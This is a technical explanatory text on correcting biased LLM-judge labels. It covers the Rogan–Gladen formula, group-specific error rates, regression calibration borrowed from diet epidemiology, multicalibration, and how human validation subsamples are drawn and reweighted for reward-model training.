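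Nondifferential error is a less likely explanation for the results of the second study, which examined whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. Human labels showed a difference of about 0.24 in favour of credit, but labels from two of the eight models showed the opposite. Apart from sampling error, nondifferential errors by a labeller that does better than chance can't reverse a difference. Either those two models treated good and bad news differently, or their labels had little connection with the human ones.

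### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The Rogan–Gladen formula, which earlier showed what a pass mark really admits, also recovers the true share of good answers in a whole set:

true share = (judged share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen designed this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is the J of the earlier formulas, called Youden's J after the statistician who proposed it in 1950 to rate diagnostic tests. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. When J is 0, the formula divides by zero. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026) that no correction could work in that case, because the judged share would be the same whatever the true share was.

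J is also the fraction of a gap between groups that remains after nondifferential errors, so Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by J instead of accuracy. In one case, 8.3% of 1,000 answers broke a safety rule. One judge flagged 76% of these and passed 85% of the acceptable answers, for a J of 0.61. Another flagged 57% and passed 92%, for a J of 0.49. The second judge was more accurate (90% against 85%) because most answers were acceptable, but it would preserve less of a real difference between two language models. The recommendation assumes that a judge has the same error rates on every model's answers, which Collot and colleagues acknowledge would be false if the judge favoured its own.

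Lee and colleagues estimate sensitivity and specificity from a validation subsample of items labeled by both a human and the judge. They put the estimates into the formula and calculate a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in those estimates. To test the method, they estimated the win rates of six language models on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and users' votes as the truth. They used a random 10% of the votes to estimate the error rates and the rest to check the results, and repeated this 100 times. The correction reduced the average error for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, though they were 18 to 27 points wide. Because the split was random, the judge's error rates differed between the two parts only by chance, so this test shows how well the formula works when its main assumption holds.

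A simulation by Lee and colleagues shows that the correction still works when the share of good answers differs between the validation and test data, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It uses the judge from their earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Suppose that 75% of the validation answers are good but only 50% of the test answers are. The judge calls 60% of the test answers good, and the formula gives the correct share, (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 50%. A simpler method, the basic form of prediction-powered inference, adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the validation subsample. That average is zero here because this judge's mistakes cancel out when 75% of the answers are good, so the estimate stays at 60%.

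The Rogan–Gladen correction therefore still works when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates on good answers and on bad answers stay the same. Lee and colleagues warn that length, style or type of prompt could break this condition. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue similarly that when language models stand in for survey respondents, their agreement with people in one setting can't guarantee that they are free of systematic bias in another.

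Researchers sometimes have to rely on the condition without testing it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. Its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity was 0.968 on a validation set built around AI-written reviews. The analysis also used these rates for pairs of human-written comments, an assumption the paper describes as plausible but untested.

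### Correcting with the wrong group's error rates

The condition fails for the judge with a specificity of 0.90 for short answers and 0.60 for long ones. Its sensitivity is 0.90 for both groups, and half of the answers in each group are good. A developer who pools the validation data finds a specificity of 0.75, so the pooled J is 0.90 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.65.

| | Truly good | Judge calls good | Corrected with pooled rates | Corrected with the group's own rates |
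|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 50% | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| Long answers | 50% | 65% | 62% | 50% |
| Gap (points) | 0 | 15 | 23 | 0 |

The pooled correction divides by J to restore a real gap that random errors have shrunk. Here the judge's errors created the whole gap, so the division widens it from 15 points to 15/0.65 = 23 points. A reward model trained on the uncorrected labels would learn an advantage of 0.62 in log-odds for long answers. Training it to match the pooled correction would raise the advantage to 0.94.

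Checking the total would not reveal the problem. The judge calls 57.5% of all the answers good, and the pooled correction reduces this to exactly the true figure of 50%, because the errors in the two groups cancel. They stop cancelling when the mix of answers changes. If 80% of the answers in a new set are long, the judge calls 62% good and the pooled correction gives 57%, although the true share is still 50%. Language models often write longer answers as reward training proceeds, so a correction that was right at the start could become wrong.

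*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* derives a formula for the error from borrowing rates. Let q₁ and q₀ be the judge's true sensitivity and specificity for a group, and let q₁*, q₀* and J* be the borrowed values. The corrected share is then wrong by

[θ(q₁ − q₁*) − (1 − θ)(q₀ − q₀*)]/J*.

For long answers, this is −0.5 × (0.60 − 0.75)/0.65, or 11.5 points too high, and for short answers it is 11.5 points too low. The same mismatch causes larger errors with a weak judge because J* is in the denominator. At a J* of 0.2, each error would be 37.5 points.

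### A comparison that pointed the wrong way

James Fiedler, who derived the formula, simulated comparisons between two language models to see how far the judge's J could differ between them before the correction became unreliable. The second model was truly 5 points better, and the judge's J for the first was 0.3. When J was 0.3 for both models, the uncorrected judge would on average have found a gap of only 1.5 points, and the correction worked as intended. As J rose for the second model, the correction became steadily more biased because it used one set of error rates for both. When the difference in J reached 0.3, the corrected estimate was further from the true gap than the uncorrected one, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap less often.

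Fiedler then tested real judges on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions and explained their reasoning. A judge, Mistral Large, saw the reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A third of the questions were the validation subsample. The shared correction applied the error rates measured on Qwen's answers to both models, as a developer might do when a new model arrives and there is no money for more labels.

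In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The table shows the resulting estimates of accuracy.

| Biology | Gemma | Qwen | Gap (points) | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 | |
| Judge, uncorrected | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with Qwen's rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
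| Corrected with each model's own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Gemma was better, but the judge put Qwen well ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled Qwen's lead. Both intervals exclude the true gap and zero, so an analyst would have confidently concluded that Qwen was better. Most of the reversal comes from the difference in sensitivity, since the judge rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's. Its specificity was poor for both (0.35 and 0.40). If a reward model learned these verdicts as anchor labels and could tell the two models' answers apart, it would give Qwen's answers an advantage of 0.72 in log-odds. With labels from the answer key, it would instead give Gemma's answers an advantage of 0.25.

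Fiedler proposes reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a shared correction. In biology this check would have given a clear warning, because the 95% interval for the difference was 0.13 to 0.46. In mathematics the warning was much weaker. J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. That difference was still large enough for the shared correction to put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen (interval −15.6 to −3.0), when Gemma was in fact 0.3 points ahead.

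J can also be equal in two groups whose error rates differ. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.65 on long answers, and the reverse on short ones, has a J of 0.60 on both, yet it creates a 30-point gap between them. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately for each group would reveal the difference.

The law questions show the opposite problem, in which the judge gets the gap between two models nearly right but both scores wrong. Gemma and Qwen answered 33.4% and 30.8% of the questions correctly, but the judge marked 72.3% and 69.8% of their answers correct. Because it overestimated both scores by about 39 points, it found a gap of 2.5 points, close to the true gap of 2.6. This error doesn't affect the ranking of the two models, but a developer who used such verdicts to decide which answers meet a pass mark would accept far too many.

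### Correcting each group separately

The obvious fix is to estimate the error rates separately for each group. Edwards and colleagues give the formula in this form for epidemiologists who compare groups, and Lee and colleagues suggest doing the same for short and long answers. In the worked example, using each group's own rates removes the bias completely and gives the correct 50%.

The price is a less precise estimate. When judge labels are so plentiful that they add no noise of their own, the variance of the corrected share in a group is approximately

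[(1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/J²,

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers that people have labelled in that group. Splitting the validation subsample makes m₀ and m₁ smaller, and a group that the judge handles badly also has a low J. For Gemma's biology answers, where J was 0.09, an error of one point in the judged share moves the corrected share by about 11 points. That is why the interval for the last row of the table is more than 100 points wide.

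The trade-off is less extreme in the worked example, but still severe. Suppose people label 200 short and 200 long answers, and half of each group is good, so the true gap is zero. Correcting each group separately gives an estimated gap of zero, plus or minus about 12 points. Pooling the labels gives 23 points, plus or minus about 3. The pooled interval is much narrower, but it is far from the true gap.

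Human labels are sometimes more useful without the judge. Lee and colleagues compared their correction with averaging the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected judge has the smaller variance only if J is above about 0.71 and the share of good answers is not too far from half. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, though a GPT-4.1-mini judge did on an easier benchmark. In the worked example, the correction has a smaller variance than human labels alone for short answers, where J is 0.80, but a larger one for long answers, where J is 0.50.

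Prediction-powered estimators handle a weak judge better because they give its labels less weight. In biology, one of them correctly ranked Gemma ahead, but it estimated the gap at 14.9 points. The true gap was 4.8 points, just outside the estimator's interval of 5.9 to 23.7. The estimator also required labels for both models' answers.

Edwards and colleagues mention a useful check that needs no extra labels. Some combinations of error rates and judged shares are impossible. For example, a judge that does better than chance and has a specificity of 0.75 passes at least 25% of any set. If it passes only 15%, the formula gives a negative answer, and the specificity is wrong for that set unless sampling error explains the low share. But passing the check proves little. In the worked example, even the wrong corrected shares lie between 0 and 100%.

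Separate corrections work only if the developer chooses the right groups. If the judge's leniency depends on headings and bullet points, splitting answers by length will remove only the part of the error that length predicts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that judges' bias toward formatted text varied with the type of content, so correcting for style alone would leave an error on each topic. Correcting for every combination of two lengths, two styles and ten topics would take 40 groups, each with its own sensitivity and specificity to estimate.

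### From answer keys to human preference

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the error rates. Yang and Wang's results and Fiedler's simulations therefore show what differential errors do to an estimate, but not how often real judges make such errors or how large they are.

The MMLU-Pro test used real judges, but its standard of truth was an answer key. The judges had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, which is slightly different from what the key measures. If a model reached the right answer by faulty or incomplete reasoning, a judge that rejected the reasoning followed its instructions, but the analysis counted this as a miss. This may have happened often with Gemma's biology answers. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had the same sensitivity for them as Mistral Large, 0.746, which suggests that something about the answers led both judges to reject some of them.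 The case still shows that a correction can fail when error rates differ between models, but it is weaker evidence that the judge was unfair to Gemma.

A multiple-choice question with an answer key has one right answer, however long or well formatted the explanation is, so neither quality should affect the judge's label. Most prompts have no such key. When people judge an essay or a piece of advice, length and formatting may be part of what they like, and only human labels within each group can show whether the judge gives these qualities more weight than people do.

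Few studies have such labels. *Judging the Judges* gave two people 30 pairs of answers, each with one answer formatted in markdown (such as headings and bullet points) and one in plain prose. The people preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. With only 30 pairs, the human figure could easily be off by 15 points or more, so the evidence is strong for the most biased judges but thin for the least biased. The study also collected comparisons, which don't give a sensitivity or specificity for absolute labels.

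*What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) does concern absolute ratings, in this case of answers given in research interviews. It examined 40 cases in which a language model disagreed most with human raters. In 10 of them, the answer was short, such as "mm-hmm", and the model rated most of these lower than people did. In 19, the speaker used unexplained terms specific to a culture or profession, such as military abbreviations. A judge could plausibly err more on both kinds of answer, but we can't tell from this study because it didn't examine how common they were among the cases where the model and the raters agreed.

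## How regression calibration corrects judge scores, and what it leaves uncorrected

Correcting a judge separately for 40 combinations of length, style and topic takes 80 numbers, a sensitivity and a specificity for each. A regression that assumes the adjustments add up needs only 13: a constant, a slope for the judge's score, one adjustment each for length and style, and nine for the ten topics. It can also use scores out of ten without turning them into binary verdicts. Nutritional epidemiologists have long used this approach, called regression calibration, to correct what people report about their diets.

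### Correcting a food questionnaire

Large studies of diet and disease use questionnaires because they are cheap, although people misreport what they eat. Some participants also provide a better measurement, such as a 24-hour urine sample that shows how much potassium they consumed. Researchers regress that measurement on the questionnaire answer and on characteristics such as age and sex, then use the equation to predict everyone's true intake. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (Shaw and Shepherd, 2026) traces regression calibration to Prentice in 1982. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* (Bennett, Landry and colleagues, 2017) covered 126 studies and found that it was the most common correction in the field.

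*Improving Transportability of Regression Calibration Under the Main/External Validation Study Design* (Li, Spiegelman and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of regression calibration. The version in the 2006 textbook by Carroll and colleagues replaces reported intake with predicted intake in the analysis of disease. Rosner and colleagues analyse the reported intake and then correct the result. If each extra gram reported on the questionnaire corresponds to 0.4 extra grams eaten, and body weight rises by 0.02 kg per reported gram, the corrected effect is 0.02/0.4 = 0.05 kg per gram eaten. In a linear model like this one, the two versions give the same answer.

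The calibration equation and the disease analysis have to take the same characteristics into account. Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses*, studied potassium and high blood pressure among Hispanic and Latino adults, and used dietary supplements as one of the predictors of potassium intake. When the blood pressure analysis also adjusted for supplements, 20% higher potassium intake was associated with 24% lower odds of high blood pressure. Without that adjustment, the odds were 10% lower, and the 95% interval was consistent with no effect. Boe and colleagues therefore warn against using one calibration equation for every analysis.

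Potassium intake is a predictor in that study because the researchers use it to explain blood pressure. AI judges can also supply predictors. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) applies the method to patient characteristics that AI systems extract from medical records. It shows that two systems with identical precision and recall can bias an analysis by different amounts. An anchor label, however, is an outcome that the reward model learns to predict, which changes what calibration has to achieve.

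### Calibrating anchor labels

To calibrate anchor labels, people score a subsample of the answers that the judge has already scored. The developer then fits a regression that predicts the human score from the judge's score a and features z₁, z₂ and so on, such as length and topic:

ĥ = α + βa + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

The prediction ĥ replaces the judge's score as the anchor label for every answer, including those that nobody has scored.

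Suppose that human scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, that half of the answers are long, and that people rate long and short answers equally highly on average. The judge agrees with people exactly, except that it adds 0.5 to every long answer. Its scores have a mean of 3.25 and a variance of 1 + 0.0625, so the best straight line for predicting the human score has a slope of 1/1.0625 = 0.94:

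ĥ = 3 + 0.94 × (a − 3.25).

| Average score | Short answers | Long answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Judge | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Calibrated on the judge's score alone | 2.765 | 3.235 | 0.47 |
| Calibrated on the score and length | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Calibrating on the score alone corrects the overall average, but partly by lowering the scores of short answers, which the judge had scored correctly. It leaves 0.47 of the 0.5-point gap between long and short answers of equal quality. Because the calibration line rises, it never changes which of two answers has the higher score, so a short answer still has to be half a point better than a long one to tie with it. Including length in the regression corrects the error exactly, by subtracting 0.5 from every long answer's score.

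The general condition follows from how a reward model learns. Take a group of answers that the reward model can't tell apart. With a squared loss on the anchor labels alone, their reward moves toward the average of their labels, when it should be the average human score h. The error for that group is therefore the average of ĥ minus the average of h, and calibration succeeds if

average of (h − ĥ) = 0 for every kind of answer that the reward model can tell apart.

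A least-squares fit achieves part of this automatically. In the validation subsample, the leftover errors h − ĥ average zero overall and among the answers that have any given yes/no feature included in the regression. They need not average zero among answers with a feature that the developer leaves out, such as bullet points, so the reward model can still learn the judge's bias toward that feature. Leaving out a feature is harmless if it wouldn't improve the prediction of the human score beyond what the judge's score and the other features provide.

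The assumption that adjustments add up can also fail. Suppose the judge adds 1 to long tax answers and short cooking answers, but not to the other two combinations. If the four combinations are equally common, the average bonus is 0.5 for long answers, short answers, tax answers and cooking answers alike. A regression with length and topic as separate features therefore adjusts only for the overall average. With quality as in the earlier example, it leaves long tax answers and short cooking answers 0.4 points too high and the other two combinations 0.4 points too low. To detect the pattern, the developer would have to include the combination of length and topic as a feature.

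### When calibration makes labels worse

The condition can fail even with an unbiased judge. Suppose the judge's scores equal the human scores plus random noise of equal variance. A high score is then partly due to noise, so the regression halves its distance from the mean: ĥ = 3 + 0.5 × (a − 3). Suppose also that people rate some recognisable kind of answer, such as complete and correct proofs, 5 on average. A reward model trained on enough of the judge's raw scores for these proofs would learn 5, because the noise averages out, but one trained on the calibrated labels would learn 4.

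In a diet study, the noisy measurement is a predictor. The noise makes the estimated relationship too flat, and regression calibration corrects this. When the noisy measurement is the outcome, as a judge's score is for a reward model, the estimated relationship is already correct on average, and replacing the outcome with a prediction flattens it. Shaw and Shepherd therefore advise against simply replacing a continuous outcome with its predicted value. The developer could avoid this flattening by giving the regression every feature that the reward model uses, but a reward model takes the whole text as input.

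One alternative is to remove the judge's estimated bias and leave its noise alone. Shaw and Shepherd describe a 2012 analysis that corrected an outcome by subtracting an estimate of its bias, and Shaw (2018), in *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure*, developed an extension of regression calibration for continuous outcomes with both systematic and random errors. For a judge, the developer can reverse the regression, so that it predicts the judge's score from the human score and the features,

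a = c₀ + c₁h + c₂ × (1 if the answer is long) + noise,

and then solve for h:

h* = (a − c₀ − c₂ × (1 if the answer is long))/c₁.

If the noise averages zero for every kind of answer, the error in h* does too, and the proofs keep their average of 5. This correction is the counterpart of the Rogan–Gladen formula for scores, and it has a similar weakness. When the judge's scores barely change with quality, c₁ is small, and dividing by it magnifies the noise and any bias from omitted features. The human scores also have to be precise, because they are now the predictor. If each one comes from a single inconsistent rater, the estimate of c₁ is too small and the h* values are too spread out.

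### Calibrated scores and pass marks

Calibrated scores vary less than human labels do, as predictions from any regression do. This is a common objection to them. The National Cancer Institute describes such predictions as having Berkson error, meaning the truth equals the prediction plus independent noise. The variance of the human labels is therefore the variance of the predictions plus that of the noise. If predictions and labels have a correlation of 0.7, the standard deviation of the predictions is 0.7 times that of the labels.

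Suppose the human scores follow a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the pass mark is 4. People would pass 15.9% of the answers, but if the correlation between judge and human scores is 0.7, only 7.7% of the predictions reach 4. With a pass mark of 2, people would pass 84% of the answers, while 92% of the predictions would pass. The two shares are equal when the pass mark is at the mean.

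Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the mark. Answers with a prediction of 4 have an average human score of 4, and human raters would pass half of them. So 4 is the right threshold for the predictions if the developer wants to accept only answers that are more likely than not to deserve a pass. Stretching the predictions until they vary as much as the labels would make this decision worse, because answers with a stretched score of 4 would have an average human score of only 3.7. Some of the variation in human labels may also be disagreement among raters, which the reward doesn't need to reproduce.

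The smaller spread does matter when the developer wants to know how many answers people would pass. Boe and colleagues advise calibrating the quantity that the analysis will use, instead of calibrating a score and transforming it afterwards. The developer would label each answer in the subsample by whether people gave it at least 4, then use those labels to predict every answer's probability of passing. An answer with a predicted score of 3.5 has about a 24% chance of passing, so it counts as 0.24 of a pass instead of none. The average of these probabilities over all answers is the correct pass rate, 15.9%.

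Another remedy is multiple imputation, which Shaw and Shepherd recommend for many problems of this kind. *Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019) treats the missing human scores as gaps in the data and describes regression calibration as filling each gap with its predicted average. Multiple imputation instead fills each gap several times with random draws from the plausible values. The draws restore the spread of the scores, but the average for each kind of answer is the same as under regression calibration, so the proofs in the earlier example would still average 4.

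Uneven shrinkage is a bigger problem when a developer selects answers with a pass mark. Suppose that the correlation between judge and human scores is 0.9 for maths and 0.5 for essays, and that people would pass 15.9% of each. A pass mark of 4 on the predicted scores accepts 13.3% of the maths answers but only 2.3% of the essays. A developer who trains on the accepted answers therefore includes maths answers at almost six times the rate of essays, although people rate the two subjects equally. Lowering the mark until the total number of accepted answers is right would still leave too few essays.

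### Causal Judge Evaluation

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested calibration on answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They wanted to estimate the average quality of each system's answers, not to train a reward model. Five systems, which the paper calls policies, answered every prompt: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with altered instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system designed to give confusing, low-quality answers. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano. The paper treated scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, as the truth and called them "oracle" scores.

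Landesberg and Narayan used isotonic regression instead of a straight line. It finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the judge's score rises. Suppose that answers with judge scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have average oracle scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. The middle two averages are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression assigns 0.5 to both groups if they are the same size. The overall average stays the same. An optional earlier stage combines the judge's score with the answer's length, and isotonic regression then uses this combination in place of the judge's score. Only with this stage can a short answer rank above a long one that has a higher judge score.

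The table averages results over many sample sizes and numbers of oracle scores. The hostile system counts toward the ranking but not toward the typical error.

| Scores used | Typical error in a system's average (0–1 scale) | Pairs of systems in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, uncalibrated | 0.083 | 90.9% |
| Calibrated on the judge's score | 0.022 | 91.8% |
| Calibrated on the score and length | 0.026 | 94.4% |

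Calibration on the score alone removed most of the error in level but hardly improved the ranking. Adding length to the calibration improved the ranking but made the levels slightly less accurate. On this evidence, a developer who needs a pass mark has less reason to add length than one who only compares systems.

In 50 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals from uncalibrated scores never contained the true average. They were narrow, because each rested on many scores, but they were in the wrong place. Calibration alone didn't solve this. When the analysis treated the fitted curve as exact, the intervals contained the truth only 15% to 52% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan raised this to about 95% with two changes. They refitted the curve on up to 2,000 resampled versions of the data, to measure how uncertain it was, and they corrected the estimate for leftover error:

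estimate = average of f(S) over all answers + average of (Y − f₋(S)) over the answers with an oracle score.

S is the judge's score, Y is the oracle score, and f is the fitted curve. For each answer, f₋ is the curve refitted without the part of the data that contains that answer, so the answer doesn't affect its own prediction.

Landesberg and Narayan also checked whether a curve fitted on the first system's answers worked for the other four. Their transport audit tests whether the average of Y − f(S) is zero for each new system. Three passed, but the hostile system's average was −0.31, so the calibrated scores overstated its quality by almost a third of the scale. It still ranked last, so the error affected its level but not the order. They suggest collecting 50 to 200 fresh labels for each new system. If a system fails the audit, they advise developers to recalibrate or to give no figure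 for the level. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini failed the audit when it judged its own code, with an average leftover error of −0.065.

The audit checks the condition for success across all of a system's answers together. That isn't enough for a reward model, which can distinguish between answers from the same system. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest separate checks for subgroups and for high and low scores.

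Another experiment compared calibration with the Rogan–Gladen correction on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Calibration had a typical error of 0.004, against 0.061 for Rogan–Gladen at its best threshold, and its intervals were about nine times narrower. Calibration uses the judge's full score instead of a yes/no verdict, and it doesn't divide by J, which was only about 0.41. The advantage disappeared when the share of positive cases differed between the calibration and test data. With 51% positive cases in the test data, the calibrated estimate was 0.14 too low when the calibration data had 30% and 0.14 too high when it had 70%. The Rogan–Gladen estimates stayed within about 0.007 of the truth on average.

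The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 shows why calibration failed. When half of the answers are good, 75% of those it calls good are good, but when only a fifth are good, the figure drops to 43%. Calibration estimates this percentage on one set of answers and applies it to another set with a different share of good answers.

The main experiment used GPT-5 instead of people as the oracle, so its results show how well a cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, can imitate GPT-5. They can't show how far either model is from human opinion. If both models overrate long answers by the same amount, the bias never appears in Y − f(S), and the calibrated scores keep it. Both come from OpenAI, so shared biases are plausible.

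### Calibrating across many groups at once

A developer can add only the features they think of. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents CallM, a method that searches for the groups of answers on which a judge errs. It works on comparisons, where the judge outputs its confidence that the first of two answers is better. For example, among pairs in which the first answer is longer and the judge is about 75% confident in it, people should prefer the first answer about 75% of the time. Multicalibration requires this match at every level of confidence, for many overlapping groups at once.

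CallM uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from text. For each pair of answers, it combines the difference between their embeddings with the judge's confidence. A learning algorithm then searches this data for regions where the confidence doesn't match people's choices, and adjusts the confidence there. This doesn't require anyone to specify which pairs contain a longer answer.

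The paper proves an upper limit on the bias that remains in any group. Apart from a small allowance for imperfect calibration, the limit depends on two products. The first is the part of the judge's error that the embedding doesn't capture times the part of group membership that it doesn't capture. The second is the error in approximating the group from the embedding times a measure of the systematic error still visible in the embedding. A product is small if either factor is small, so the method can correct a bias toward long answers without identifying the long answers precisely. The limit is also divided by the group's share of the data, so the guarantee is weak for rare groups.

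Some bias can remain even when the judge is perfectly calibrated on everything the embedding captures. Suppose a judge always gives the first answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and people prefer it in half of all pairs. They always prefer it in a tenth of the pairs and prefer it 44% of the time in the rest, but the embedding doesn't distinguish the two groups. The judge is perfectly calibrated overall but wrong by 50 percentage points in the smaller group. If the developer adds group membership as a feature, both products become zero and only the allowance for imperfect calibration remains.

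The experiments used five datasets, with 709 to about 74,000 comparisons each, and a 30-billion-parameter judge from Meta. Without being given a list of groups, CallM reduced calibration errors by a median of 64% for the bias toward answers in a particular position, 60% for the bias toward longer answers, and 46% for the bias toward answers from the judge's own model family. The best results from the rival methods were 36%, 22% and 31%, in the same order. CallM had an advantage because most of those methods used no human labels, but in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias it also beat ordinary calibration methods that used the same labels it did.

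Naming the groups reduced the error for length by another 32% on average. On the largest dataset, where the error had already fallen to 5.6%, compared with 19.2% for the best rival, it reduced the error by another 49%. CallM also raised the judge's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average. On the largest dataset, the judge's agreement with people's choices rose from 63% to 69%.

These gains took many labels, with four-fifths of each dataset used for training, or about 59,000 comparisons for the largest. On the smallest, which had fewer than 600 training comparisons, naming the groups still left errors of around 12% for position and model family, although some of that may be noise from measuring them on so few pairs. The paper also warns that CallM inherits any flaws in the human labels, and that it can't show whether a feature such as length actually causes the judge's error.

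For anchor labels, the main limitation is that CallM calibrates choices between two answers, which don't determine the scale's zero point. The same condition for success applies to absolute scores, and multicalibration would be a natural way to meet it for many kinds of answer at once, but the paper leaves scores for single answers to future work.

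## How a human-labelled subsample is drawn and used

Every correction described so far depends on a validation subsample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The subsample is internal if it comes from the answers whose labels need correcting, and external if it comes from elsewhere. External subsamples often exist already. For example, a developer could estimate a judge's errors on HelpSteer2, where people have rated the answers, and apply the correction to a new language model's answers. This works only if judge and human labels are related in the same way in both sets of answers.

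### When a correction does not transfer

Epidemiologists often borrow a calibration equation from another study. Li, Spiegelman and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction*, worked out when this is safe. In the simplest version of their model, a questionnaire answer equals the true value plus random noise. A regression that predicts the true value from the answer then has the slope

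slope = v/(v + σ²),

where v is the variance of the true values among people with the same recorded characteristics, and σ² is the variance of the noise.

The slope depends on the people as well as on the questionnaire. With σ² = 1.44, it is 0.41 when v = 1 and 0.51 when v = 1.5. In the more varied group, a high answer more often reflects a truly high value. Suppose a researcher estimates the slope in that group and uses it in a main study where v = 1. The uncorrected effect there is 41% of the true one. Dividing it by 0.51 instead of 0.41 raises it to only 80%.

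Simulations by Li and colleagues support this. The corrected effect was 9.6% too small when the validation group had 1.2 times the variance of the main study, and 19.5% too small when it had 1.5 times the variance. Without correction, the effect was 59% too small. Differences between the two groups in average or distribution shape did not make the correction less accurate as long as the variances matched.

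They also studied exercise and heart disease in 18,510 men, using exercise diaries to validate the questionnaire. The corrected effect was −0.19 using diaries from 484 men in the same cohort and −0.10 using diaries from 187 men outside it. The uncorrected effect was −0.06. The outside group had the smaller variance, which by the formula should have made the corrected effect too large. Something else must explain the shortfall, perhaps more accurate questionnaires in that group, or chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. Matching variances are therefore a useful check, but the errors have to be similar too.

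The developer needs anchor labels to have the right level as well as the right slope, so a different average also matters. For the noisy but unbiased judge from the previous section, the calibrated label is 3 + 0.5 × (a − 3). If the average human score rises from 3 to 4, the judge's average also rises to 4, but the average calibrated label rises only to 3.5.

### Training changes the answers

Reward training is meant to cause this kind of shift. The language model learns to write answers with higher rewards, so the share of good answers should rise. But it also learns to write answers that the reward model scores too highly, which can make the judge's errors more common. As a result, a subsample that was internal at the start of training is external a few thousand steps later.

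The obvious remedy is to pause at intervals and have people label a random sample of the current answers. In the earlier simulation by Lee and colleagues, the simpler correction, based on an old subsample, left the estimate at 60% when only 50% of the answers were good. In a new subsample, the judge would call about 60% of the answers good and people about 50%, and this difference would supply the missing correction. New labels would also reveal a change in the judge's error rates, which the Rogan–Gladen formula would not account for if it used the old rates. Landesberg and Narayan's transport audit can show when the old correction has stopped working.

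Developers can also reweight old human labels when the compared answers came from a different language model, as *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does. It weights each answer by the probability that the current model would write it, divided by the probability that the other model would, and multiplies the two answers' weights to get the weight of the comparison. Answers typical of the current model then count for more.

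These weights can become extreme. If the current model gives each of an answer's 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) a probability 2% higher than the old model did, the answer's weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. A few answers can then dominate the correction. Reweighting also can't help with kinds of answers that the old model never wrote, so it suits small changes to the model better than large ones.

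### Drawing answers with known probabilities

Even an internal subsample can mislead if somebody picks it by hand. Developers like to have people label disputed answers, such as those on which two judges disagree, because the judge is more likely to be wrong about them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are disputed, and that the judge scores these 1 point too high on average and the rest 0.1 too high. Its average error across all 1,000 answers is 0.19. If people label 50 answers of each kind, the average error in the subsample is 0.55, almost three times the true average.

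Weighting solves this if the developer knows each answer's chance of selection. Here the disputed answers make up 10% of the set and the others 90%, so the weighted estimate is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If people had labelled only disputed answers, weighting could not recover the error in the rest.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, give the general formula. If answer i has a known probability πᵢ of selection, its corrected label is

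aᵢ + (Sᵢ/πᵢ) × (hᵢ − aᵢ),

where a is the judge's label, h is the human one, and S is 1 if people labelled the answer and 0 if not. Suppose the judge gives an answer 4, people would give it 3, and the chance of selection is 10%. The corrected label is 4 if nobody labels the answer and 4 − 10 = −6 if somebody does. The average over many draws is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−6) = 3, which is correct, although no single draw gives 3.

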